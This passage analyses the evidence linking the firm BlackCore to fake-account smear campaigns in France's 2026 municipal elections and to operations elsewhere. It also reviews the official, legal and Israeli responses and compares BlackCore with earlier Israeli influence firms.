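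Domain records also contain registration dates and sometimes a name. Three of the four French sites from February 2026 used the same pair of Cloudflare name servers, which browsers use to find a domain. Cloudflare assigns each pair from a large set and tends to reuse it for a customer's other sites. A matching pair is therefore weak evidence that the sites belong to one customer, since unrelated customers can share a pair.

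These records can mislead in other ways. People register domains under false names or through services that hide their names, and once an owner lets a domain lapse, anybody can buy it. Addresses also change hands, so a shared address means much less if the two domains used it a year apart. Viginum gives registration dates for many domains but seldom says when they shared a server.

### From BlackCore's server to the Scottish comments

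The route from BlackCore to Scotland has three links, and they get weaker along the way.

The first link is the server that proposals.blackcore.online shared with electric-marinade.com. This link is strong, for the reasons above, but a contractor could still own the server and rent space on it to BlackCore. Electric Marinade would then be BlackCore's supplier, not another name for BlackCore.

The second link connects electric-marinade.com to the fake charity "Sadaqah Palestine". Viginum found only three domains associated with Electric Marinade's mail server, including electric-marinade.com and the charity's domain. Somebody normally has to set up a private mail server to handle another domain's email, so strangers seldom share one by accident. This is fairly strong evidence that the same technical people worked on both domains, but weaker evidence that the domains had the same owner, because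 one freelance technician might have set up email for two customers.

The third link is a group of accounts that commented on the charity's posts on X. Viginum reports that accounts from this group later commented on posts by John Swinney and the SNP. It published lists of the French and Angolan personas, but not of the 256 accounts active in Scotland. It also does not say how many of those 256 had commented on the charity's posts, so readers cannot tell whether the overlap was a handful of accounts or nearly all of them.

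Even a complete overlap would show only that the same commenting service worked on both jobs, and that service may well have had other customers. The third link is moderately good evidence that the same bots operated in Scotland, but weak evidence that BlackCore sent them.

A chain like this is less certain than any of its links. If, to use invented figures, the three links had independent chances of 95%, 80% and 50% of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 38%. A series of fairly convincing findings can therefore lead to a conclusion that is more likely wrong than right, although BlackCore could also have been involved in Scotland by some other route.

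Viginum also found the same accounts commenting on X posts by the man who registered Iron Mind, a company whose domain hosted a copy of the persona software. He might control the accounts or have bought comments from whoever does, but they might also have commented without his asking, as they do on other people's posts. The finding makes it more likely that the bots belong to BlackCore's circle, but it doesn't show who wanted them in Scotland.

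### The French campaign and the route through Angola

Viginum investigated the French campaign more thoroughly than the others, but it does not report that any of the six French websites shared a server with BlackCore.

Viginum based the connection on several weaker pieces of evidence. BlackCore advertised the methods that the operators used in France, such as getting personas into Facebook groups, but any competitor could have advertised them too. BlackCore registered its domain on 22 August 2025, and nine of the X accounts used in the French campaign changed their usernames that same month. The name changes are good evidence that the nine accounts had one owner by then, since separate buyers would be unlikely to rename them all in the same month. The overlap with the domain registration is only weak evidence that the owner was BlackCore.

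The better evidence connects the operations to BlackCore through Angola. Two former French personas liked posts by four Angolan personas, and BlackCore's website had a page about training for the Angolan government. A second trail leads from the charity's telephone number to a TikTok channel, then to the logo of "Politizando Angola", and then to Facebook groups that the Angolan personas had joined. Since September, the evidence has also included the internal report on the Angolan course, which the Citizen Lab matched with material that had been online.

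The likes are limited evidence, though, partly because reused accounts may have changed owners. One of the two former French personas, "Amélie Charpentier", became "Shirel Matana" in March 2026, the month Le Monde exposed the French campaign. Viginum doesn't say when the likes appeared. If the operators sold their compromised accounts after the exposure, the likes might have come from a new owner. Anne-Sophie Dhiver of Viginum told Pédech that reselling accounts is one way people make money from foreign interference.

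Viginum's lists suggest that somebody produced many of the accounts in bulk. Ten of the 48 Angolan accounts have Facebook identification numbers that begin with the same six digits. Facebook assigns these numbers roughly in order, so the ten accounts were probably created around the same time. But a seller who makes hundreds of accounts could supply one batch to several firms. An investigator who saw only the similarities between the accounts would then wrongly conclude that a single firm ran them all.

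However, a single operator using one stock of accounts for several jobs would explain the renamed "Alex Dupuis" account and the French comments that Viginum saw more easily than a series of sales would.

The strongest argument for BlackCore's role in France is Meta's statement to Reuters, which does not depend on Viginum's server evidence. Meta said that the network behind the African operation BlackCore took credit for was tied to the French campaign. BlackCore might have claimed credit for somebody else's work, and Meta published no details of the tie. But it is unlikely that BlackCore's claim and Meta's link are both wrong in a way that happens to agree with Viginum's separate findings.

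BlackCore, or people who worked closely with it, therefore probably ran the French campaign. Viginum has been more cautious in public. Dhiver told Pédech only that Rokh Solis "could" share characteristics with BlackCore's activity, and based this partly on Viginum's knowledge of the Israeli influence business. Viginum's technical findings are firmer, but they concern Israel more than BlackCore.

### Hebrew file names and account locations

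The French websites contained two traces of Hebrew. On "L'Alternative 2026", the guide for Muslim voters, some image file names included Hebrew characters. This is an easy mistake to make, because a computer set to Hebrew gives screenshots Hebrew names by default. The file names are stronger evidence of language than of location, since a Hebrew speaker can work from Paris or London.

The other trace was on the Forsane Alizza site. Its file data led Viginum to an account on Canva, a design program, that had a Hebrew team name and appeared to be located in Israel. The account was created on 14 September 2025, the same day the site's domain was registered. The matching dates make it unlikely that the operators had merely reused a stranger's old picture.

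File data usually identifies the person or computer that made a file, and the maker may have had nothing to do with the campaign. The author's name that recurs in images on three other French sites appears to be South Asian, so the operators probably hired a designer. The Hebrew text in the file data of BlackCore's own logo is a personal name, and Viginum found a Facebook profile with that name belonging to a man who seems to build websites and automation tools. Viginum wrote only that the profile could correspond to the name. Even if it does, he may only have drawn the logo.

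The evidence from account locations is mixed. The TikTok account of the invented Catholic movement was located in Israel, according to an outside tool that reads such data. Its earlier English videos used a hashtag warning that "the West is next", which pro-Israeli circles had promoted since the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The sound on at least one video still carried the account's old name, "Ireland Real News". Viginum found traces of a similar account, "True Irish Voice", also located in Israel.

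But two other TikTok accounts in the French operation had locations in the United Kingdom. None of the 16 X accounts that Viginum lists had a location in Israel. Eleven showed only "Europe", three the United Kingdom, one Switzerland and one France. These accounts could still have been run from Israel, because an operator can change the location a platform sees by routing the connection through another country. For the same reason, an Israeli location doesn't prove that an account was run from there.

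A self-reported profile location is even weaker evidence. "Romi Shushan" and "Shirel Matana" claimed to live in Israel, but other accounts claimed to live in Chicago, and nobody treats that as evidence of an operator in Illinois. The screenshot that an operator apparently uploaded by mistake is not much more informative. Its date has the year first, which Viginum notes is unusual in France, but that isn't the usual order in Israel either.

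It seems much more likely that careless operators left these clues than that somebody planted them to frame Israelis. A Russian or domestic operator might have welcomed that result, and a few Hebrew file names would be easy to fake. But the forger would also have needed to post pro-Israeli videos from an apparently Israeli account more than a year before the election, open an Israeli Canva account on the right day, and mislead Meta, which also traced the activity to Israel.

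### The accounts that shared ELNET's posts

ELNET is a pro-Israel organisation that promotes ties between Europe and Israel. Monnier and Roulot note that it has registered as a lobby for its work in the French parliament. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, it launched a campaign called Agir Ensemble ("Act Together"). Viginum noticed both ELNET and Agir Ensemble because fake accounts on X kept sharing their posts.

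Of the 16 X accounts on Viginum's list, 12 had shared posts from ELNET, Agir Ensemble or both. Nine accounts, including eight of those 12, followed the "Blog de Sophie" account. On Facebook, the personas "Lea Leclerc" and "Camila Savard" reposted the same videos from ELNET France in December 2025.

This overlap helps connect the accounts to one another, because invented French people who all promote the same fairly specialised organisation and follow the same new and obscure blog very probably have one operator. Viginum also counts the sharing among its signs of a foreign actor, as Dhiver did when she spoke to Pédech. It is the weakest of those signs, because anyone in any country can share a post by ELNET France.

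Sharing a group's posts does not show that the group ordered a campaign or even knew about it. The same two Facebook personas also shared posts from the national council of French evangelicals and from Christ Apostolic Church France, and neither organization has been accused of running a smear campaign in Marseille.

There are several possible reasons why the accounts promoted ELNET's posts. ELNET might have hired somebody to promote them, with or without knowing that this would involve fake accounts. A supporter might have paid for the promotion as a favour. The operators might have had another client with similar views, or might have used real posts to give their personas a believable political history before the election. The last possibility would also explain the churches. In each case, the smears against LFI could have been a job for a different client.

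Monnier and Roulot asked ELNET for its reaction and got no answer. In their headline, they accuse it of trying to stifle LFI candidates, which is more than Viginum found. They also describe the operation as the work of proxies for Benjamin Netanyahu's government. The evidence in their article for ELNET's role is that ELNET's posts were shared. Its silence isn't further evidence, since the two reporters have long been critical of it.

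### Galacticos AI, Iron Mind and SNI

Viginum found no legal registration for BlackCore, Electric Marinade or Omri Systems, but three other names that came up in its investigation belong to registered businesses.

The login page for the "Avatar Data Generator" on omrisystems.com named Galacticos AI, so Viginum thinks the company may have developed the program. If so, Galacticos would be a supplier and might know very little about what its customers do. The program was probably not for software testing, which also requires invented names and biographies, because it calls them "avatars" and sits beside a tool for finding Facebook groups. Galacticos denies any connection with BlackCore. The denial could be true if someone copied its program without permission or falsely credited the company on the login page.

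Iron Mind has a copy of the same program on its own domain, at an address containing "dev", which developers normally use for a version they are still working on. This suggests someone at Iron Mind built or maintained the program. A man who describes himself as Israeli registered the company in Sweden on 30 October 2025, two months after BlackCore's domain appeared. He also heads businesses in Britain and Sweden that sell online promotion, mainly with automated tools, including one that writes LinkedIn comments. When Viginum completed its report in June 2026, Iron Mind's websites were still working, but the BlackCore, Electric Marinade and Omri Systems sites had gone.

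The evidence on SNI is weaker. The configuration of the server that BlackCore shared with Electric Marinade listed a database called "sni-staging". Developers use staging systems to test software before releasing it, so somebody may have been preparing software for SNI on that server. Viginum says only that a link to SNI's domain is possible. SNI's connection to Galacticos is clearer, because Galacticos registered its domain through SNI in April 2024.

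Both companies have their registered address at a law firm in Tel Aviv, but lawyers routinely lend their address to clients, which makes this less suspicious. One of the firm's lawyers also appears to be a director of Galacticos, and Viginum found photographs and social media connections that link him with people from SNI and Iron Mind. This evidence shows that some of these people know one another, as would be expected in a small industry concentrated in one city.

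Viginum lists 30 apparently fake LinkedIn accounts that reacted to BlackCore's only post there. Of these, 26 had also reacted to a post connected with the law firm. The accounts listed locations as far apart as Singapore, Buenos Aires and Padua, so they are unlikely to belong to a group of colleagues. Most likely the same person or service promoted both posts. But a seller of LinkedIn reactions has many customers, and a marketing agency may have bought the reactions to the law firm's post without telling the firm.

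Shared suppliers make influence operations harder to trace. *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus* (Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir, 2026) examines how hostile states use criminal services to run such operations. One of its main points is that suppliers are easy to replace, because an operator who loses one vendor can buy the same service from another. It follows that two unrelated operators may also buy from the same vendor, and then share servers, accounts or software without having any other connection.

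The flyingpenguin blog post *Viginum Just Wrote a Sales Brochure for Blackcore Disinformation* suggests that the names without legal existence are disposable fronts, while the registered toolmaker stays in business after each exposure and supplies the next campaign. This would make commercial sense, and Iron Mind's working websites are consistent with it. However, the post comments on Viginum's findings and contains no new evidence that the toolmaker and the operators are one business. The same facts are also consistent with an ordinary software developer selling to a disreputable customer.

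Viginum wrote that it could not establish the identity or role of the company behind the French campaign because BlackCore belongs to a large group of Israeli cyber companies. Galacticos's denial is the only published reply from the three companies. Viginum's report contains no comment from Iron Mind or SNI.

### The connection to Yigal Unna

Viginum describes Yigal Unna as a central figure in this group of companies. According to Cybertech's conference biography, *Yigal Unna*, he headed the Israel National Cyber Directorate, the country's cyber defence agency, from 2018 to 2022, leading 350 employees and reporting directly to the prime minister. He previously worked for Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, and for the Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service.

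In October 2022 Unna founded Cygun, which advises governments and companies and supports new cyber businesses. Its website listed Galacticos AI among the start-ups it supported. Unna also attended a diplomatic reception at the Tel Aviv law firm in 2025, apparently representing Galacticos.

These are reasonable grounds for connecting Unna with Galacticos. His connection to BlackCore is less direct. His company supported Galacticos, whose name was on a program's login page, and the program was on a domain that had shared a server with a BlackCore page. Galacticos denies the connection on which all of this depends. Viginum presents no evidence that Unna owned or advised BlackCore, knew of its campaigns, or had heard of it before the press did. An investor or adviser who supports many start-ups can easily have one whose software is put to an embarrassing use.

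Several publications have overstated the connection. Monnier and Roulot captioned a picture from Viginum's report "the angel behind BlackCore and the anti-LFI campaign", a play on "business angel", a private investor in new companies. Mediacités' *L'État renâclerait à faire la lumière sur les ingérences israéliennes* (2026), reporting on the claims in Le Canard Enchaîné, describes the firm as close to Netanyahu, which Viginum does not say. Unna's old post brought him into regular contact with prime ministers, but he left it three years before BlackCore's domain was registered.

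Unna's intelligence career is no better evidence of a state operation. Unit 8200 trains a large share of the people who later found Israeli cyber companies, so almost any investigation of the sector will eventually reach someone who served there. Viginum's report includes no reply from Unna and doesn't say whether Viginum asked him for one.

### The clients nobody can name

The only likely client identified is some part of the Angolan state, but the ministry and the source of the money are unknown. TRT World reported that the governments of Angola and Togo did not immediately respond to requests for comment in June.

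Viginum has not identified a client for the operations in France, Scotland and New York. Dhiver told Pédech that Viginum's open-source methods do not allow it to trace an operation back to "a possible sponsor". More investigation of the same kind would probably not help, because a domain record may show who rented a server but not which client paid the operator.

Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir cite a finding by the European Union's diplomatic service that 65% of the foreign manipulation it detected could not be attributed.

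The choice of targets in France, Scotland and New York makes it reasonable to suspect a pro-Israeli client, or an operator with pro-Israeli views, but this is an inference from motive, made without direct evidence. LFI has many enemies in France, including parties that wanted to win the same cities, and the material about Islamists would have suited anyone who campaigns against Muslim immigration.

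The operation in Angola also makes it harder to argue that BlackCore chose its targets for its own political reasons. Its people apparently promoted whatever the customer wanted. If they sold the French campaign on the same terms, their own opinions would be almost no guide to the buyer's. The client could even have been French, since Viginum's criterion of a foreign actor concerns who was involved in the interference, and an Israeli contractor would meet it regardless of who paid.

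## How governments and courts responded

Viginum lacks the power to demand bank records or question witnesses, which finding BlackCore's clients would require. By the end of May 2026, French prosecutors and intelligence services were looking into the campaign against LFI's candidates. In June, the French government said it had asked Israel for help.

### Public notices during the campaign

On 7 January 2026, a month before the operators registered the first attack sites, the French government set up an election-protection network known by its French initials, RCPE. According to Pédech, its members include the interior ministry, Viginum, the media regulator Arcom and the commission that checks campaign accounts. Nicolas Roche's secretariat for defence and national security coordinates the network.

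Roche described the network's work to deputies on 28 April, in a closed hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026). The members met every week from early February and published a bulletin each Friday on the foreign interference they had detected, including weeks when they had detected none. They had published eleven by the time of the hearing. They also warned parties and candidates before publishing anything about them. LFI and its candidates therefore had official confirmation during the campaign that somebody was attacking them with fake accounts, but the warnings did not identify the attacker.

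The network cannot order anyone to remove anything. It reports fake accounts to the platforms, which decide whether to remove them under their own rules. Roche thought the platforms cooperated better than usual because they knew a public bulletin was coming and disliked being shamed during an election. Sites with addresses ending in .fr are easier to deal with because Afnic, the association that manages those addresses, can ask the owners to confirm their identity and suspend the sites if they don't reply. This takes about six days and worked well against a set of fake local news sites run from Russia, but Afnic has no authority over sites ending in .com.

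### The delayed report

Roche promised the deputies a full report on the elections before the end of May. He said the network would finish it the following week.

The report had still not appeared on 20 May, when Le Canard Enchaîné reported that officials had redacted and shelved it. According to Mediacités, which summarised the article, the weekly said the network's members had met about the report on 5 May. It also said that Viginum had given the foreign and domestic intelligence services a fuller document on BlackCore, and that a government committee on information manipulation had met about it on 13 May, the day Reuters named the firm. Le Canard Enchaîné accused the intelligence services and the courts of being slow to act.

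Piquemal put the accusation to the government in parliament the same day. He asked whether and when it would publish the report, and whether it would summon the Israeli ambassador. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, answered that the government was hiding nothing and would publish the report. LFI deputies kept shouting "When?", but he gave no date. He also did not address the alleged redactions or the question about the ambassador.

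The government published the report on 11 June, along with Viginum's technical report on Rokh Solis. Roche had promised publication in May, so the report was eleven days late, and it came more than five weeks after the meeting of 5 May. If officials ever meant to withhold the report, they changed their minds within three weeks of the article.

The claim about redactions is harder to check without an earlier draft. The technical report names BlackCore and details its servers and its links to other Israeli firms, so the most embarrassing part remains. But Reuters had named the firm a month earlier, so there was little point in omitting the name by June. A shorter public version would also be normal if the fuller document contained leads that the intelligence services were still following.

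LFI also complained more broadly of unequal treatment. At the April hearing, its deputy Arnaud Le Gall pointed out that Viginum had blamed a Russian group for smearing a candidate in Paris but had blamed nobody for the attacks on his own party. He suggested that naming a culprit is easier when the country is hostile than when it is an ally. Roche replied that Viginum already knew the Russian group's infrastructure extremely well, whereas tracing a new one takes time. Viginum had attributed 77 operations to that group by May 2025 and more than 160 by the time of the hearing, so the technical explanation is a good one. However, it better explains why no culprit was named in March than why none was named in late May, when the findings were apparently ready.

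### The criminal investigation

On 27 May, a week after the exchange in parliament, Paris prosecutors announced that they had opened an investigation on their own initiative. Stargardter (2026) reported in *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign smear campaigns in local elections* that the investigation would draw on separate inquiries already under way in Marseille and Toulouse and use a specialised national cyber police force. The section in charge handles military affairs and attacks on the fundamental interests of the nation.

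Le Canard Enchaîné said nobody had opened an inquiry into BlackCore, while Nuñez said legal action was under way. Both statements could have been accurate on 20 May, since the local inquiries concerned what had happened to the candidates. By then the intelligence services were also trying to find out who had commissioned the campaign, according to TRT World's *France probes Israeli firm over potential interference in local elections*, which relays Reuters' article of 13 May. But intelligence work is separate from a criminal case and may never produce anything a court can use.

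The prosecutors listed three suspected crimes: foreign espionage, election fraud through false news or fraudulent manoeuvres, and online advocacy of terrorism. The last presumably refers to the revived Islamist group Forsane Alizza, though the prosecutors did not say so. They announced no suspects, and it is unclear how far the investigation has progressed since.

The list leaves out foreign interference. The prosecutors explained that in French law the term covers only acts by a foreign state, and that nobody had reported suspecting such an act. If a foreign company or private individuals abroad ordered the smears, they would not be guilty of foreign interference. In a January circular, the Ministère de la Justice (2026) had already said that people commonly understand the term as one state's intervention in the domestic politics of another. Viginum's own definition also covers private firms,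 so it can classify a campaign as foreign digital interference even if a court would not.

Delogu had started his own case on 18 May, with a complaint to an investigating judge in Marseille. Delogu's written question to the interior minister lists the offences, and several match particular parts of the campaign:

| Offence in Delogu's complaint | Part of the campaign it seems to fit |
|---|---|
| Public defamation | The accusation of rape on the leaflets and the blog |
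| Digital identity theft | The website in his own name |
| Attempted coercion by threat | The supposed journalist's 48-hour deadline |
| Fraudulent manoeuvres to influence the vote | The campaign as a whole |
| Foreign interference | The campaign, if a foreign state was behind it |

The complaint also covers complicity in defamation, online harassment, criminal association and the deliberate manipulation of electoral information. As prosecutors read the law, the foreign interference charge would fail without evidence that a state was behind the campaign. Charges of defamation and identity theft look more likely to succeed because they don't depend on the client's nationality, but a court would still need a defendant.

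Delogu based the charge of manipulating electoral information on article L. 163-2 of the electoral code, which lets a judge issue an emergency order during an election campaign. Roche said such a ruling can take as little as 48 hours. But parliament wrote the article in 2018 for national elections, and Roche told the deputies that the authorities could not use it in the municipal ones and suggested extending it. He also called the penalties under article L. 97, which punishes the use of false news to distort a vote, "ridiculous" and suggested raising them.

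An emergency order might have been useful against the Sophie blog, which was online for a month before the first round, but the operators could have put the same page at a new address within an hour. The order would have had no effect on the leaflets.

### The challenge in Toulouse

In a separate case, Piquemal asked the administrative court in Toulouse to annul the election he had lost. The case was still pending when Mediacités reported on it in May.

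French election judges need more than proof of cheating to annul a vote. They also consider how much the cheating could have mattered given the margin between the candidates, Roche explained. Piquemal lost by more than six percentage points, so he would need evidence that the posts about him reached a wide audience, and Viginum found almost no evidence of that.

His lawyer, Xavier Sauvignet, suggested that the impact of the fake advertisements on the website of La Dépêche du Midi could be colossal, citing the newspaper's figure of 22 million advertising impressions a day. But that figure counts every advertisement on the site. The fake ones were up for about four hours. If traffic were even through the day, the site would have shown fewer than four million advertisements in that time, and an unknown share of those were fake. Sauvignet was right to ask for exact numbers, though they would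 help the case against BlackCore only if somebody could also connect BlackCore to the advertisements.

### Israel's answer

At the 11 June press conference, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France had asked Israel to explain BlackCore's actions and to help find out who was behind the smears. He added that Israel would have done the same to the French ambassador if a French company had interfered in Israel. This suggests that France had raised the matter with Israel's ambassador, as LFI had demanded.

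Israel's embassy in Paris confirmed the contact. It said Israel had "no intention to interfere in the French political process", nationally or locally, and that it was waiting for details from the French investigation before conducting its own (*Israeli Firm BlackCore Suspected of Meddling in New York and Scotland Votes, France Says*, Reuters via Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The embassy did not say whether the authorities knew who ran BlackCore.

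France wants Israel to identify people whom French investigators can't reach, but Israel wants the results of the French investigation first. Viginum published server addresses, domain names and company names that same day, which would have been enough for Israel to start an inquiry, although asking for evidence first is reasonable.

### Whether Israel regulates influence services

Israel requires companies to have a licence to sell spyware abroad. In December 2021, after the scandal over the phone-hacking tool Pegasus, the defence ministry tightened the terms. Janes' *Israel tightens regulations around cyber exports* describes a declaration in which buyers must agree to use cyber and intelligence products only to prevent terrorism or investigate serious crimes. Under the declaration, expressing an opinion or criticising the state is not in itself terrorism. Israel Hayom's *Israel seeks to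 further tighten guidelines on cyber tech exports* (2021) adds that the terms forbid targeting people for their political affiliation, and that Israel can revoke the licence and have the system shut down if a buyer breaks the terms.

A campaign against one party's candidates would clearly violate such terms. So would a course in making a government look popular, since that has nothing to do with terrorism or serious crime. But the terms apply only to products that need a licence, and it has not been established that influence services need one.

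Orient XXI's *Disinformation*, an opinion article about Team Jorge, says Israeli law forbids exporting military and security technology without the defence ministry's approval, even for companies registered elsewhere. Tal Hanan, who led Team Jorge, had told undercover reporters that the authorities did not regulate him. The article calls this a lie, arguing that a ministry unit keeps track of former members of the security services and must have had reasons to let him operate. Even if that is right, the ministry could have tolerated his business without licensing it. The article also demands that the ministry release its permits for sales of disinformation, but does not show that any exist.

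Whether the rules would cover BlackCore probably depends on which part of its service is in question. Officials can list spyware because it is a specialised product. BlackCore seems to have sold mostly labour, with fake accounts and a commercial language model, and officials would struggle to define that as a security technology without also covering ordinary marketing agencies. The rules could more plausibly cover the persona software, but it is unclear whether it ever left Israel or who owned it.

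In March 2026 Israel repealed an old order on encryption. According to Shibolet's *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026), the repeal moved many commercial products to the supervision of the defence or economy ministry. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande says a draft law on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, would cover electronic transfers of software and, in some cases, brokerage and technical assistance. A training course might count as technical assistance, but presumably only if the technology it taught was itself controlled.

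Israel has meanwhile been examining its own vulnerability to foreign influence online. In July, a month after the French request, State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman published a special report on the country's defences, *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026). In the foreword, he calls the coming election campaign an immediate challenge.

### Other governments

In June the FBI declined to comment on the New York case. The American cyber defence agency CISA, the New York police, and city and state officials did not immediately reply to Reuters. The Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat mentions no American or British investigation, only Swinney's appeal to London for action. The published evidence on the two elections would give investigators little to start from.

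The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU (2026), included Rokh Solis in a digest of recent threats, with a short summary of Viginum's findings. The entry is informational and imposes no measures on anyone.

The EU's main instrument, the Digital Services Act, regulates platforms, so the EU could use it to make Meta or X look harder for fake accounts but not to punish BlackCore. In the Assemblée nationale transcript, Marc-Antoine Brillant of Viginum says that 25,000 coordinated fake accounts would be a systemic risk to a platform, the kind of problem the act makes large platforms address. The Israeli network that Meta removed was about a twentieth of that size. Roche said the European Commission had opened its first investigations under the act, but he considered them too few and too late. The EU is also creating a centre for democratic resilience, but France insisted that it have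 no operational role, because monitoring a country's public debate is a matter of national security.

The Angolan state was probably a customer. Maka Angola (2026), an Angolan investigative site, discusses legislation there against "fake news" that targets fake accounts, bots and coordinated campaigns. If enforced evenly, the legislation would also apply to the government's own trainees. Maka Angola considers the measures useful but warns against letting the government decide what is true. It also calls for answers about Viginum's findings on the 48 pro-government accounts.

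### Why the case is hard to prosecute

A French investigating judge who wanted to know who paid for the Sophie blog would need help from several governments. The site used Cloudflare, an American company, and the accounts that promoted it were on American platforms. BlackCore's pages had used a server in Britain. One company with a copy of the persona software is registered in Sweden, and the people who used the software were probably in Israel. A request for help can take months, and a hosting company may delete its records in that time.

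BlackCore is not known to be registered as a company. If it were, the judge could look up its directors, demand its accounts and perhaps fine it. Instead, the judge has to identify individuals first, each of whom can say they only drew a logo or set up a mail server.

Countries are also usually reluctant to help punish something that is legal at home, and in many places it is not a crime to run a false profile or write a flattering comment for money. The French case is easier to pursue because the operators accused a named man of rape and copied a real charity's identity, and many legal systems provide some remedy for that. The Angolan operation would be much harder to prosecute. The government that could complain on the victims' behalf had probably paid for the course, and the victims were readers who didn't know who was talking to them.

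Roche told the deputies that France already had plenty of relevant law and mainly needed to use it more aggressively. That may be true for defamation and fraud, but the definition of foreign interference excludes a private firm working for a private client, even if both are foreign. President Macron had announced a bill against foreign interference before the hearing, but Roche would not say when the government would introduce it.

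### Naming an operator before the vote

Roche said that outside election periods, Viginum prefers to watch an influence operation rather than expose it, because it learns more about the source that way. During a campaign, it publishes its findings early and accepts that the operators may disappear.

There is a good case for naming the operator as well. Voters who know only that somebody is smearing a candidate may blame the candidate's local rivals. In Toulouse that would have been unfair to Jean-Luc Moudenc, whom nobody has linked to the operation. Naming the operator also helps journalists investigate. Within days of Reuters naming BlackCore, reporters at Libération and Haaretz found much of its infrastructure. Losing candidates also have only a short time to challenge the result. The Communist deputy Jean-Paul Lecoq raised this at the hearing, and Roche answered that the network had published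 its findings before finishing its investigations so that candidates could use them.

However, a mistaken accusation made a week before a vote is almost impossible to correct in time. Accusing an Israeli firm of attacking a pro-Palestinian party would probably have helped that party, and if the accusation had been wrong, the state would have distorted the election. Hurried officials would also be easy to deceive with planted clues. Publicity can even help an operation. Anne-Sophie Dhiver of Viginum told Pédech that the pro-Russian groups care more about being talked about than about convincing anyone. The operators of Rokh Solis seem to have wanted to avoid attention, since most of their personas vanished after Le Monde's article.

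In March the French authorities sensibly announced the operation at once and left naming the operator for later. They probably had no real choice, because tracing a new operation can take months and Le Monde exposed this one less than two weeks before the runoff. The argument for waiting was much weaker after the runoff on 22 March, when naming the firm could no longer change the result, and by mid-May the press had already named it.

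The decision also looked political because the government had appointed the person making it. Roche, who chairs the network, pointed this out to the deputies. He raised the possibility of a more independent body for the 2027 presidential election, perhaps modelled on the commission that already supervises presidential campaigns, but said the question was still open.

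## How BlackCore compares with earlier firms

In 2019, seven years before the Citizen Lab described BlackCore's course in Angola, Facebook banned another Israeli firm whose fake pages had targeted the country. By 2024, platforms and journalists had exposed at least three more Israeli sellers of influence operations. Most of what BlackCore offered looks less original compared with what these firms sold, though the course may be an exception.

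### Archimedes Group and Mind Force

Archimedes Group was a political marketing firm that advertised "winning campaigns worldwide". In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel*, Gleicher (2019) announced that Facebook had removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events, and had linked some of the activity to the firm. The main targets were Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia. The operators had bought their first advertisement in December 2012, more than six years before the removal.

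They relied on pages that looked local. *Inauthentic Israeli Facebook Assets Target the World*, a study by DFRLab, a research unit of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes pages posing as news outlets or fact-checkers and others promising leaked documents. The operators of one page claimed to be communication students in Mali, but Facebook listed its managers as being in Senegal and Portugal. A page about being proud to come from Niger used a picture of a mosque in Casablanca, as one reader pointed out.

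The two Angolan pages were about women's health and family health, and people in Israel managed both. DFRLab does not explain the pages' purpose. Health advice is an easy way to gather an audience for later political use, but Archimedes may just have had a commercial client.

In Nigeria, the network had pages both for and against Atiku Abubakar, the main challenger in the 2019 presidential election. DFRLab thought the friendly page was probably meant to identify his supporters so that the operators could show them hostile material later. The anti-government messages that Meta reported in Angola in 2026 might have been meant to identify the government's opponents for the same purpose.

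Facebook found the network through its own investigation. It banned Archimedes and all its subsidiaries and sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter. Neither Gleicher nor DFRLab identified a client. DFRLab found no common ideology across the pages and concluded that the motive was profit.

In August 2022 Meta removed a network it traced to Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes clusters of accounts focused on Angola, Nigeria and Gaza, with invented charities and media organisations that also had their own websites. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that the Angola accounts praised the ruling MPLA, criticised the opposition party UNITA and promoted the country's economy to English speakers. Part of the intended audience was therefore probably abroad, whereas the personas Viginum linked to BlackCore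 mostly joined groups for Angolans.

The client was unusually easy to identify. A man who said he worked for Mind Force described himself on LinkedIn as "Campaign Manager to Angolan Government". This is only his own claim, but it fits what the accounts posted.

Mind Force also seems to have bought likes, and Meta thinks it did so partly to convince its clients that the campaigns were working. Anyone in Luanda who received BlackCore's reaction counts in 2026 therefore had reason to be skeptical of them.

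Meta found the network through an internal investigation and banned the firm. According to Jerusalem24, a Palestinian news outlet, the Stanford researchers found no evidence of ties between Mind Force and Archimedes. Several separate Israeli sellers seem to have worked in Angola, so BlackCore's presence there isn't evidence that it descends from either firm.

### Team Jorge and STOIC

Team Jorge sold hacking as well as fake accounts. Three reporters, posing as intermediaries for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad, recorded its sales pitches in the summer of 2022 and visited its office in Israel that December. *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, an article by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reports that the group's leader, Tal Hanan, said a presidential campaign normally cost 15 million euros, but that he would accept six million for a job with only two months left.

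Hanan showed the reporters that he could read the Telegram messages of an adviser to William Ruto, who was about to win Kenya's presidential election. He then sent one of the adviser's contacts a message that read "11". He meant to erase it but deleted only the sender's copy, so the reporters could confirm the hack with the recipient.

Jorge claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful, which Forbidden Stories' *Team Jorge* describes as difficult to verify. The reporters did link more than 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 campaigns run with AIMS, the group's software for managing fake personas. The operators gave these personas stolen photographs of real people and could connect them to working Amazon accounts to make them look established.

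Hanan denied any wrongdoing. OCCRP's article mentions no charge against him and no ban, but the reporters learned his real name, his brother's name and the names of his companies. Investigators still lack this kind of information about BlackCore, and posing as a client to meet the firm may be a better way to get it than searching domain records again.

STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran accounts that posed as Jewish students, African Americans and worried citizens in the United States and Canada. The accounts praised Israel's military actions and criticised pro-Palestinian protesters. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) credits DFRLab's research on suspicious accounts on X with prompting Meta's investigation. Meta's automated systems were already disabling many of the accounts, and the operators kept replacing them, probably with accounts bought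 from businesses that create them.

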